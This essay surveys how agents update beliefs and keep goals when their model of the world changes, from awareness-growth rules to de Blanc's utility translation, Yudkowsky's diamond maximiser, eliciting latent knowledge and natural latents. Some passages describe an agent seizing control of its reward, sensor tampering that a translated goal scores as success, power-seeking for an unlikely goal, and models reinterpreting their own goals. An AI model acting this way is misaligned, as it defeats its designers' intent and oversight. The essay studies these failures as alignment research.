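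### When a new idea is itself evidence

The ratio rule seems natural for the robots because the engineer's suggestion gives no reason to favour camera error over wheel error. But Steele and Stefánsson collect cases where merely thinking of a new possibility does give a reason to favour one old belief over another.

In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying they had to work late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Someone then points out that they may be planning your surprise birthday party. You now think an affair is less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, although you have seen nothing new. Friendship alone did little to explain the secret visit, but friends planning a surprise party would have a reason to meet in secret.

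The rule can also fail when a discovery only adds detail. Suppose you think tonight's film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to you that foreign dialogue can be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner has simple tastes, so you are 80% sure that the dialogue is easy. If you expect 70% of films with easy dialogue to be thrillers, but only 20% of those with difficult dialogue, the probability of a thriller becomes $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$, and the odds of a thriller against a comedy move from 1:1 to 3:2.

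A defender of the rule can say that you should have favoured thrillers all along, since you already knew about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you could not have drawn that conclusion without the idea of difficult dialogue. Another defence splits the episode into two steps. You first add the new idea with the ratios intact, then revise your beliefs in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson object that no evidence arrives between the steps to prompt the second one. This objection seems right for the film. It also shows why the defence doesn't help a designer, who would still need a rule for the second step.

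Steele and Stefánsson accept that the ratio rule may be defensible for mutually exclusive theories, such as the robots' theories. But Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, describes two cases that look formally the same, each with mutually exclusive possibilities, yet need opposite treatment.

In the first, you are staying in a flat with your friend Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and give each of them a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. Then you realise that there may be another tenant. It seems reasonable to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely, perhaps at 0.4 each, with 0.2 for the other tenant. The probability that the singer is a tenant then rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

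Suppose someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you think that the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads 0.5 and the lion 0.5. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads should stay at 0.5, and Stonehenge's probability should come only from the lion's. If you kept heads and the lion equally likely, as with Bob and the landlord, you would conclude that a fair coin favours tails.

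The two cases have the same old probabilities and the same logical relations, since the other tenant is a kind of tenant, just as Stonehenge is a kind of tails. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the ratio rule can give the right answer in both. She explains this by suggesting that people already have attitudes to possibilities they have not consciously considered, which show in how surprised they would be by them. For example, another tenant would surprise you less in what looks like communal accommodation than in a small flat you know well.

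The coin's 0.5 came from its symmetry, which a new engraving does not affect, whereas the singer's 0.5 came from counting the people in the flat. A learner that stores only the probabilities, and not the reasons for them, cannot tell these cases apart. The robots face the same choice if someone suggests that a worn tyre is distorting the wheel counts. They could treat this as a new rival to both A and B, or as one way for B to be true.

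### Rules that let the ratios change

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers Mahtani by separating two stages. The learner first revises the set of possibilities it considers, then extends its beliefs to them. He argues that her cases call for a theory of the first stage, and that we cannot properly state a rule for the second stage without one.

Other proposals loosen the ratio rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) cover discoveries that also rule out some of the old possibilities. Evan Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* goes further and allows evidence about distinctions the learner had never made. The learner behaves as if it first extended its old probabilities to the new distinctions, keeping the old totals, and then applied Bayes' rule.

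In Piermont's example, a patient might have disease D, E or F, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that F comes in two variants and that the patient's tests exclude one of them. If the patient splits F's probability evenly between the variants, he is left with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which he rescales to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. D is still twice as probable as E, but it is now four times as probable as F, up from twice. In general, the odds between two old possibilities can change only if the evidence excludes part of at least one of them, and if it excludes part of only one, the odds can never shift in that one's favor.

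This works well for the patient but not for the film. You still think that the dialogue might be difficult, so you have excluded nothing, and Piermont's rule would keep thrillers and comedies equally likely. Piermont accepts that becoming aware of something can itself be informative. If you found out that the dialogue was easy, the rule would barely constrain your new probabilities. Easy dialogue cuts across all the old possibilities, and in such cases the rule requires only that whatever had zero probability still has zero. Piermont regards this kind of evidence as a paradigm shift. The rule is therefore weakest for the discoveries that change a learner's ontology most.

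A learner may also be unsure of its old probabilities. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, considers an agent that weighs several priors and acts on the most probable one. Suppose it is 90% confident in a prior that makes two events equally likely and 10% confident in one that makes them two to one. After a discovery, there may be ten ways to extend the favoured prior, which split its 90% into 9% each, and only one way to extend the rival, which keeps the full 10%. The agent then switches to the rival and the odds jump to two to one, even though every extension follows the ratio rule. An agent that averaged over the priors would avoid the jump, so the example counts against picking a single best model at least as much as against the ratio rule.

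### Evidence that came before the theory

The robots heard about theory C before they felt the push, but evidence often comes before the hypothesis that explains it. Wenmackers and Romeijn imagine a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. This result is 3.2 million times as probable if the kitchen is careless ($0.2^5/0.01^5$), so she becomes almost certain that it is. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive.

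The five results seem to support this idea strongly, and she sees no need to order a sixth dish. But updating on them by Bayes' rule cannot raise the idea's probability, because she already knows the results, so $P(e) = 1$ and $P(h \mid e) = P(h)$. This is the problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Scientists do count old evidence in favour of new theories, as they did with Mercury's orbit and general relativity.

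Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 that the support comes from learning that the new theory implies the old evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn are sympathetic but point out that this assumes the theory already has a probability. They start by asking how it gets one.

Their "open-minded Bayesianism" comes in two main forms, both of which preserve the ratios among old hypotheses. The vocal form writes the catch-all's prior and its prediction as unknown symbols, like $\tau$ and $x$ above. It gives a new hypothesis a prior out of $\tau$, as if the hypothesis had been there from the start, and then applies all the evidence. If the inspector gives contamination 1% and the two kinds of kitchen 49.5% each, the five positive tests raise contamination to

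$$\frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.495 \times 0.2^5 + 0.495 \times 0.01^5} \approx 0.98,$$

setting aside whatever remains in the catch-all. The silent form avoids the symbols. All its probabilities are conditional on the truth being among the named hypotheses, and the inspector chooses the new hypothesis's present probability $p$ directly and multiplies the others by $1-p$. The silent form is easier to calculate with, but leaves it to her judgement how much the old results should count.

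Giving new hypotheses credit for old evidence can keep a learner from converging on the true hypothesis, even when that hypothesis is already on its list. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that no version Wenmackers and Romeijn propose guarantees convergence, because false hypotheses made to fit the past can keep arriving. Suppose a fair coin has landed ten times, and someone proposes that it was bound to land exactly as it did and will show heads from now on. That hypothesis gave the ten results a probability of 1, against 1/1,024 for a fair coin, so even with a prior of only 1%, its probability rises to 91%. The next tail refutes it, but by then someone can propose another hypothesis that fits all the results so far.

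Sterkenburg and de Heide propose treating a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the learner did, and limiting its prior. Old evidence then neither helps nor hurts the hypothesis, and these changes restore a form of the convergence guarantee. But the inspector could no longer count the five dishes as evidence that the strips were contaminated, so she would have to open a new packet and test again.

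That drawback seems acceptable when tests are easy to run and hypotheses are plentiful, as when a language model proposes them after reading all the data. A prior that falls with description length, like the weights in Solomonoff's mixture, might be a compromise. A hypothesis made to fit ten random flips needs about ten bits to spell them out, which lowers its prior by a factor of roughly 1,024 and offsets what it gains from fitting the data. The hypothesis that the strips were contaminated takes few words to describe and would keep most of its support. Such a prior would still depend on the choice of description language, as Solomonoff's does.

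### Estimating the chance of something new

The statistician Sandy Zabell studied a situation in which a learner can estimate the chance of novelty. Suppose a naturalist catches butterflies one at a time without knowing which species live in the area. She cannot give a probability to any species she has never heard of, but she can give one to the next butterfly belonging to a new species. After $T$ catches, with $k$ species found so far and $n_j$ butterflies of species $j$, Zabell's rule is

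$$P(\text{new}) = \frac{\alpha k + \theta}{T + \theta}, \qquad P(\text{species } j) = \frac{n_j - \alpha}{T + \theta}.$$

A larger $\theta$ makes novelty more likely early on, and $\alpha$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, determines how much past novelties raise the chance of more. Suppose ten butterflies have been caught, six of one species, three of another and one of a third. With $\theta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the chance that the next is a new species is $2.5/11$, about 23%. With $\alpha = 0$ it is $1/11$, about 9%, which is the answer given by a rule Augustus De Morgan published in 1838.

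The assumption of partition exchangeability makes this possible. As Schipper (2022) explains in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, the probability of a grouping of catches into species may depend only on the sizes of the groups, not on the order of the catches or the names of the species. Among three catches, for example, two of one species followed by one of another must be as probable as one of one species followed by two of another. Zabell's rule also requires that the chance of novelty depend only on $k$ and $T$, and the chance of a known species only on $n_j$ and $T$.

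Schipper shows that partition exchangeability does not by itself guarantee the ratio rule, but Zabell's rule satisfies it. If the naturalist's eleventh butterfly belongs to a new species, the denominator grows from 11 to 12 and the odds among the three old species stay the same. Zabell's rule also avoids the catch-all's main difficulty, because the naturalist only has to predict whether the next catch will be new, which she can do without knowing what an undiscovered species would look like.

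Schipper suggests applying such rules to research and technology, provided that each attempt follows a similar procedure. That condition is hard to meet in science, because one discovery, such as the telescope, changes the chance of the next. A delivery robot could reasonably use Zabell's rule to estimate how often it will meet an unfamiliar kind of object on its usual rounds. The estimate would become unreliable if the robot moved to a hospital. Even on its usual rounds, the robot could not use the estimate to tell whether the next unfamiliar object would be a new kind of chair or an open lift shaft.

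## Keeping a goal's meaning when the ontology changes

Suppose the delivery robot is now nearly sure that the small room is a lift car. Its utility function, which the programmers wrote without lift cars in mind, still gives 1 to parcels in "a room next to reception". To rank any plan that involves the lift, the robot needs a utility function that applies to the states of its new model. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits Peter de Blanc with first defining this problem.

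De Blanc wanted a systematic way to translate a utility function between models. Programmers would write the function by hand for a model they understood, and a fixed procedure would translate it to other models, ideally to a whole family of possible models before anyone switched the agent on.

### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to its next state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. For each action $x$, a table $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states, with one column for each starting state. Another table, $A$, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model $O_0$ and the new model $O_1$ may have different numbers of states, but they have the same actions and sensors.

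The translation runs from new to old, because the old utility function can only score old states. A map $\phi$ turns each new state $j$ into a probability distribution over old states $i$, and the new state's utility is the average:

$$U_1(j) = \sum_i U_0(i)\,\phi_{ij}.$$

De Blanc requires $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. If the models have nearly the same structure, $\phi$ should nearly be a one-to-one matching. To find such a map, he adds a second map from old states to new, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. He then requires each model to simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. To predict an action's effect in the new model using the old one, the agent translates its starting state with $\phi$, applies the old table $T_0^x$, and translates the result back with $\phi^{-1}$.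 The result should be close to what $T_1^x$ predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of sensor readings should agree.

De Blanc measures the mismatch by KL divergence and picks the two maps that minimise the total:

$$\sum_{x}\Big[D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

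Here $D$ sums the divergences between corresponding columns, taking the models' own tables as the truth. De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term that is incompatible with the table sizes, so the last two terms here follow his description in words.

### The corridor with a fifth place

In De Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensors detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four places have utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1, from left to right. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

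De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making small changes that lowered the total. It got stuck at several different solutions. In the best of ten runs, $\phi$ matched each new place to the old ones with these probabilities:

| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
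| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end maps to the matching end, and the middle place counts as about half of each of the two old inner places. Multiplying by the old utilities gives

$$(0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1)\,\phi = (0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1),$$

so the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc considers this the most natural answer. He allows that one could, at a stretch, argue for stopping a step short, since the corridor is longer than the agent had thought.

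The models simulate each other less well in the middle. If the agent steps right from the middle of the five new places, it is certain to reach the fourth. In the old model, it starts in the second or third place with about equal probability and moves to the third or fourth. It reaches the third old place with probability 0.503, and the map back turns that place into the fourth new one with probability 0.715. The simulation therefore gives the correct result a probability of only $0.503 \times 0.715$, or about 0.36, a loss of about 1 nat. De Blanc's remark that translating a state there and back nearly recovers it is true of the old places, which return to themselves at least 85% of the time, but the middle of the five new places does so only 28% of the time.

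The original goal survives because it concerns an end of the corridor, which the sensors can detect. Suppose the goal had been to stand in the third of the four places. The same map gives the new places utilities of about 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, so the agent goes to the fourth place. This is right if the programmers meant "next to the right end" and wrong if they meant "third from the left". Both descriptions refer to the same place in a corridor of four, so the old utility function would be the same under either meaning.

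Colthurst (2013) raises a related difficulty in a response to de Blanc. An agent is on a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and the utility of each position is its number. The agent discovers that there are really a hundred positions and translates each new position into an old one by dropping the last digit. Positions 50 to 59 now all have utility 5, so an agent at 50 sees no benefit in moving to 59, although it used to want to go as far along the line as possible. A reader replied that de Blanc's map gives probabilities, so the new utilities can change gradually. This partly works in the corridor, where old utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. There are no flat stretches, but the steps are uneven.

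But the agent still needs some way to value distinctions that its old model never made. Colthurst proposes giving it "meta-preferences", a prior over utility functions that favours smooth, symmetrical and simple ones. The agent would pick the most probable function that agrees with the old one on average. Designers would have to supply these meta-preferences, and the right choice isn't always obvious. If a robot is risk-averse about one resource and then discovers another, its old utility function doesn't determine whether it should be risk-averse about the new one too.

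Colthurst also doubts that the agent needs to search for $\phi$, because evidence for a new ontology usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity ruled out relative speeds above that of light, but it also came with a rule for combining speeds. Colthurst's point seems right for many changes. A robot that has split "closed" doors into shut ones and ajar ones knows which old state each came from. The evidence helps less with a lift car between floors, which was not in any old state.

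### What matching cannot recover

A small case that de Blanc does not discuss shows a limit of his method. Suppose the old model has two states, in which a sealed parcel holds either a real diamond or a perfect copy. The sensors give the same reading in both, and no action changes one into the other or reveals which is which. The utility is 1 for the real diamond and 0 for the copy. The new model also has two states like this, $a$ and $b$. Mapping $a$ to the diamond and $b$ to the copy fits perfectly, with a total divergence of zero, but so does the reverse mapping, which makes the agent prefer $b$ instead of $a$.

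De Blanc's rule that names don't count makes this unavoidable. If a goal concerns a difference that neither actions nor sensors reveal, matching the structure of two models cannot recover it. A richer model might capture the difference, for instance if a camera had recorded which parcel came from the jeweller. But people do have such goals, like owning an original painting and not a perfect forgery.

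In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a worse failure, because the best-fitting map is unique and wrong. Suppose the old model has two states, parcel present and parcel missing, and the camera shows which. The new model adds a state in which the parcel is missing but someone has taped a photograph of it over the lens. If $\phi$ maps this state to "missing", the old model predicts an empty shelf with certainty while the camera shows a parcel, so the divergence is infinite. Mapping it to "present" fits what the camera shows. The translated utility function therefore scores the photograph the same as the parcel, which is what the designers most wanted to avoid.

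### A diamond maximiser that believes only in atoms

De Blanc's agents could at least list their states. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Yudkowsky chose diamond because it is precisely defined as a carbon atom covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Any difficulty in specifying the goal therefore can't come from the complexity of human values.

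The programmers may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, and even if they do, they may not know how the agent's model represents carbon atoms.

The second gap is very wide for AIXI, because there is no general rule for finding objects inside an arbitrary program that predicts well. In an extreme example from Yudkowsky, the best predictor might simulate a whole universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and has some motive for predicting AIXI's inputs. To count diamonds, the utility function would have to find that civilisation and decode its thoughts. Even this would work only if the civilisation had a concept of diamond and had worked out how many exist in AIXI's surroundings. Only the program's outputs have a known format, because they must match AIXI's camera signal. But a goal defined on those outputs, such as seeing pictures of diamonds, would lead the agent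 to put pictures in front of the camera.

The programmers could instead fix the format of every hypothesis. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei. They build AIXI-atomic, a variant of AIXI whose hypotheses are all simulated universes of classical atoms. Each atom has a type number and a list of the atoms it bonds with. Carbon is type 6, so the utility function counts type-6 atoms that bond with exactly four other type-6 atoms. The agent can count these atoms in any future it considers. To set other problems aside, Yudkowsky also assumes the agent knows how simulated light striking its camera turns into data.

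Now the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. Classical atoms don't behave as those results require, but they can form a computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent therefore comes to believe in an enormous computer made of atoms, much as a robot that can model only rooms and doors could explain a lift only as a computer built out of rooms. This hypothesis has a low prior because it takes many bits to describe, but with enough data its better predictions make up for that, and the agent's hypothesis space contains no competing hypothesis about quarks or quantum fields.

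The agent's goal no longer applies to anything in our world. On its best hypothesis, everything people can touch is data in the computer's memory, so a diamond in a jeweller's window contains no type-6 atoms. Only diamonds in the outer universe, where the computer supposedly stands, count toward the goal. The agent will choose its actions for their possible effects on that universe, and Yudkowsky says it is not obvious what it would do.

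He adds that the result would be the same if the agent did believe in quarks but gave every universe made of them the same utility, $c$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the agent still gives to universes of fundamental atoms. The expected utility of an action $a$ is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,c + \varepsilon\,\mathbf{E}[\text{diamonds} \mid a,\ \text{atoms are fundamental}].$$

The first term is the same whatever the agent does, so only the second affects its choice, however small $\varepsilon$ is. This suggests that the agent won't stop acting when the thing it values probably doesn't exist. Even if the chance that its kind of diamond exists is only one in a billion, the agent still has a reason to gather resources and power in case it does.

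### Rebinding "carbon"

A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and would change its count to match. Yudkowsky calls this utility rebinding and writes that nobody has proposed even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's map could be considered a candidate, but it requires a finite list of states, and de Blanc says finding the map is impractical for large models.

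A formula would also leave some questions open. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same chemical bonds as carbon-12, but it has two more neutrons and is radioactive, slowly decaying into nitrogen. An ontology without neutrons did not settle whether "carbon" included it. Whether a carbon-14 diamond should count depends on what the diamonds are for, which the utility function doesn't record. Chemists redefining the elements could pick whichever definition made their theories work best, but the agent's choice of definition also determines what it will make.

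Yudkowsky compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once people describe minds by their parts, such as a frontal cortex of a certain size, empathy, planning and language, a chimpanzee has some of the parts and not others. Even if everyone agrees on which parts it has, they still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of parts makes that decision, even if they don't intend to.

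He suggests separating the clear cases from the doubtful ones. A procedure might rebind "carbon" to at least carbon-12 and flag carbon-14 for someone to judge. In the delivery robot's building, ordinary rooms would still count as rooms, and the lift car would be flagged as doubtful. This seems sensible, because a robot can do a lot of useful work with the clear cases while the doubtful ones wait. But the approach assumes that the procedure can recognise a doubtful case, which de Blanc's map failed to do when it produced a confident answer for the taped-over camera.

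This problem is more likely to arise when an agent finds a better way to represent the world than when it discovers new physics. A practical agent would model the world at several levels, thinking about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. Yudkowsky expects it to find more efficient ways of representing diamonds long before it discovers anything new about what they consist of. Each improvement could break a utility function that refers to the old representation. He knows of no theory of how an agent should reason with models at several levels, even with unlimited computing power.

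### Goals about inputs, readable models and causes

The simplest way to avoid translation is to define the goal over the agent's observations, since the camera sends the same pixels whatever the agent believes about the world. De Blanc rejected this because a reward signal is only a proxy for what the agent's builders want. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* gives a more precise reason. Suppose people send a large reward whenever they like the state of the world, and leave the agent to infer what they like. The agent may conclude that they like diamonds, or that they like the reward to be sent. As long as rewards follow diamonds, both hypotheses fit, and no observation can refute the second. The agent then has an incentive to take control of the reward. If it tries, it receives the reward and takes that as success.

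*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2019) allows rewards that the agent cannot perceive. Kosoy chooses the reward functions so that no translation between ontologies is needed, but finds that the problem is not learnable without certain assumptions about the reward. The real diamond and its copy help show why, since no amount of experience would teach the agent which one it has.

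Yudkowsky prefers to restrict the hypothesis space to a language that people can read but that can still account for any pattern of observations. One example is a dynamic Bayesian network, which represents the world as variables with causal links from one moment to the next. In such a model, programmers can ask what caused a picture, a question that has no clear meaning for an arbitrary program. He hopes that the simplest accurate model would already contain a category for diamond, which a search program could then find by description. Carbon, for instance, would be a thing made of six of one smaller thing, six of another and six of a third, with bonds to four similar things in a tetrahedral pattern. Programmers could repeat the search whenever the model changed, which they could not do if the goal referred to "category 803,844".

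This approach has the same weakness as AIXI-atomic. The best network might describe the world only by simulating some other program, and the search would then find nothing or the wrong thing. It would help to know that good models of the same world must share some categories, which the theory of natural latents is meant to establish.

If nobody can describe the target in advance, programmers could label some pictures of diamonds and tell the agent to value whatever causes them. But a picture has many causes, including the diamond, the lamp, the camera and the person who chose the label. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* reduces this problem to a toy case. The game of life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. Scientists who do not know the rules have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and notice that B often fires 100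 steps after A. The cause is a glider, a small pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, but the scientists can only describe it as something that travels from A to B. An AI that knew the state of every cell would have to work out which cells they meant. It would also have to tell a glider from a machine that sets off both sensors 100 steps apart, even though both produce the same sensor readings.

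*Eliciting latent knowledge* studies a version of this problem for neural networks. One network predicts the world, and researchers train a "reporter" to answer questions about what the predictor represents. The reporter could translate those representations, or it could work out what a person watching the camera would believe. During training, both approaches usually give the same answers because the people who label the training data are usually right. The answers differ when someone has tampered with the camera. In practice, Christiano and colleagues would train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. They think this could plausibly work in straightforward cases, but would almost certainly fail for large models that have learned to run optimisation processes of their own.

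Pointing to causes inside a readable model seems the most promising of these approaches, because it is the only one that both targets the diamond and offers some way to find it again after the ontology changes. It still needs a readable model that predicts well and a way to choose among causes. Asking the programmers would settle some doubtful cases, if the agent can still identify its programmers in the new ontology.

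### Objections to the problem's importance

Strictly speaking, AIXI-atomic never has an ontological crisis, because an agent with a fixed prior and a utility function over the same ontology cannot abandon that ontology. It can only get more confused or explain what it sees using the old parts, and its utility function still applies to those parts. The failure is that the goal no longer matches what the designers intended. On this view, the main question is how well an agent's values generalise to unfamiliar situations of any kind. New physics should pose no special threat to values that generalise well in ordinary cases, and an agent whose values generalise badly will cause trouble long before it learns any new physics.

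A commenter on Yudkowsky's page makes a related objection. Everyone seems to agree, the commenter argues, that writing a model of the world by hand and marking the diamonds in it won't work for any realistic goal. A workable system would have to learn what "diamond" or "programmer" means from its observations, and whatever mechanism learned the word could then learn what it refers to under the new theory. The commenter reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently had the same response.

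These objections are convincing against AIXI-atomic as a forecast of how real systems will fail, but they do not remove the problem. Some systems do replace their ontologies. OPINE-World, for example, rewrites the program that sorts its screen into objects, and a goal that named an old type of object would need translating. Learning a word's meaning from observations also leaves open which cause of those observations the word refers to. Christiano and colleagues, who are sympathetic to learning, still regard a narrow version of the translation problem as unsolved.

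People seem to keep their goals without effort when their ontology changes. Physics students learn that solid objects are quantum fields, yet keep their tastes in food and art. The usual reply is that people who lose their religious faith often do change their goals, which is Pärnpuu's main human example. A devout Christian might help the poor, go to church and choose an occupation the Bible approves of. If she stops believing in God, she may keep helping the poor, but she needs a new reason, such as common decency, and she may not find one for some of her other goals.

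The two cases differ in whether the object of the goal still exists in the new ontology. Quantum theory still predicts apples that look and taste like apples, so a student can easily match the new description to the old one. A universe without God has no state that matches "God is pleased". Pärnpuu also points out that people tend to hold a goal for several reasons. Someone who opposes stealing because he has been robbed, dislikes dishonesty and fears punishment will still oppose it if one of those reasons goes away. An AI with a single formal definition of its goal has no other reasons to fall back on.

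Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, doubts that people translate their goals. They seem to keep their old ontology and desires, and add a few rules for using the new physics in limited circumstances. An engineer can correct a satellite's clock for relativity and still plan lunch using everyday concepts. An AI might also keep an old model for its goals and a new one for its predictions, but it would need a map between them like de Blanc's. The human example is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because it may show only that people seldom have to solve the problem. *Ontological Crises* (2018) also observes that the standard examples tend to have moderately obvious resolutions, and sets out to describe one that does not.

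*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that highly capable agents are unlikely to keep a narrow goal through large changes of ontology, even if they could. An agent that wants paperclips would have to keep translating between its latest physics and a rough human category of bent wire. That takes computation, so the agent might lose to competitors that pursue intelligence and power directly. The essay does not suggest that the winners would be kind to people. It also concedes that an agent with a foolish goal might win early and then shut out its competitors.

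How much this matters depends on how much effort the translation takes, which the essay doesn't estimate. For a goal like paperclips the effort could be tiny, since any physics that works must still describe wire. The argument is stronger for goals whose objects are hard to find in the new model, because an agent under pressure to perform would then have a reason to neglect the translation. The essay says it would count as evidence against its view if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through major changes of ontology.

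### Language models that reinterpret their goals

Language models have changed part of the problem. *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they want, and that arguments about AI risk from before about 2022 assumed this was impossible. A language model can explain what a diamond is and why carbon-14 is a doubtful case, so nobody has to write a definition in terms of type-6 atoms. Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes a scenario in which fairly simple training produces an AI that makes a lot of diamonds, though not necessarily as many as possible.

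An agent can understand a goal without having it, however. One reply to Turner is that such training would at first produce a weak robot that steers towards diamonds, and that its habits might turn into something else as it became more capable. An agent built on a language model could change in this way just by thinking about itself, without learning any new physics. Training for long tasks teaches it to consider what an instruction is for, because agents that misread the purpose of a subgoal tend to fail. The same habit could lead it to consider what its own highest goal is, which nobody wrote down in a form it can look up. "Follow instructions", "earn approval" and "do what the user would want after more thought" all fit most of its training, much as "third from the left" and "next to the right end" fitted the same place in the corridor.

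However, developers train models to follow instructions so thoroughly that argument may not be able to change the tendency. A person who questions whether thirst is a worthwhile desire will still be thirsty. But a hunger striker, while still feeling hunger, acts on a goal he reached partly by reasoning. Neither comparison settles how a language model would behave.

The available evidence is indirect. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) compares the values expressed in the first and last prompts of 54 runs in which language models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts. Three values were common to all the models. Other values were typical of particular models. For example, acknowledging uncertainty appeared mostly in the Claude models and GPT-5.1. The stated values stayed stable even though the number of rewrites and the length of the prompts varied greatly between runs.

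This counts somewhat against the idea that models quickly talk themselves into new goals. But the paper warns that stable statements do not guarantee stable behaviour. GPT-4o kept the shared vocabulary of values through more than 100 rounds of changes that a blind judge could not tell apart. Rewriting a prompt also doesn't teach a model a new ontology, and in an ontological crisis the words of a goal can stay the same while what they refer to changes. A more direct test would be to give a model a goal, teach it a theory in which the goal's main term could mean either of two things, and observe which one it pursues.

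## Natural latents: concepts guaranteed to translate into a new model

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be certain that its latent variable is a function of another agent's latent variables, whatever those are.

Two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, both predict a pair of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and agree on the probability of every combination of values. Alice explains the observations with a latent $\Lambda^A$ and Bob with a latent $\Lambda^B$. As the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued, models can make identical testable predictions and still have very different internal structures, so this agreement does not by itself make Alice's concepts translatable. The only other thing Alice knows about Bob is that his latent fully explains the connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$.

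### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose a sealed container of gas has settled to an even temperature. Let $X_1$ be the positions and velocities of the molecules in one small region, and $X_2$ the same for another small region some distance away. Each region still contains a huge number of molecules.

The temperature mediates between the regions, which means that they are independent once you know it:

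$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

A hot region on the left suggests a hot region on the right. But if you already know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about the molecules on the right from those on the left, because collisions have scrambled all the other information.

The temperature is also redundant, meaning that each observation alone determines it. There are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. In the gas this holds to a very good approximation, since you can work out the temperature from the molecules in either region.

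A variable can have one property without the other. Whether the gas is above 20 °C is redundant, except in borderline cases, but it does not mediate. If you know only that the gas is above 20 °C, measuring 80 °C on the left would still lead you to expect 80 °C on the right. The temperature plus the exact position of one molecule on the left does mediate, but it is not redundant, because you could not recover that position from the gas on the right. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent.

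### A mediator determines every redundant variable

Their main theorem concerns two latents over the same observations. If $\Lambda$ mediates and $\Lambda'$ is redundant, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$.

This follows because fixing the value of $\Lambda$ makes the observations independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both always equal $\Lambda'$, so they always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. If each were a fair coin flip, for example, they would differ half the time. So $\Lambda'$ has only one possible value for each value of $\Lambda$.

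The theorem also holds approximately. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ be the error in mediation, measured as a KL divergence, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the most uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that can remain after seeing just one of the observations. Then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where the left side is the entropy of $\Lambda'$ given $\Lambda$, the average number of bits still needed to specify $\Lambda'$ for someone who knows $\Lambda$.

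If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent mediates, so it determines hers. This is half of the answer to Alice's question, and it holds whether Bob thinks in terms of temperature, average molecular energy or something no human has thought of.

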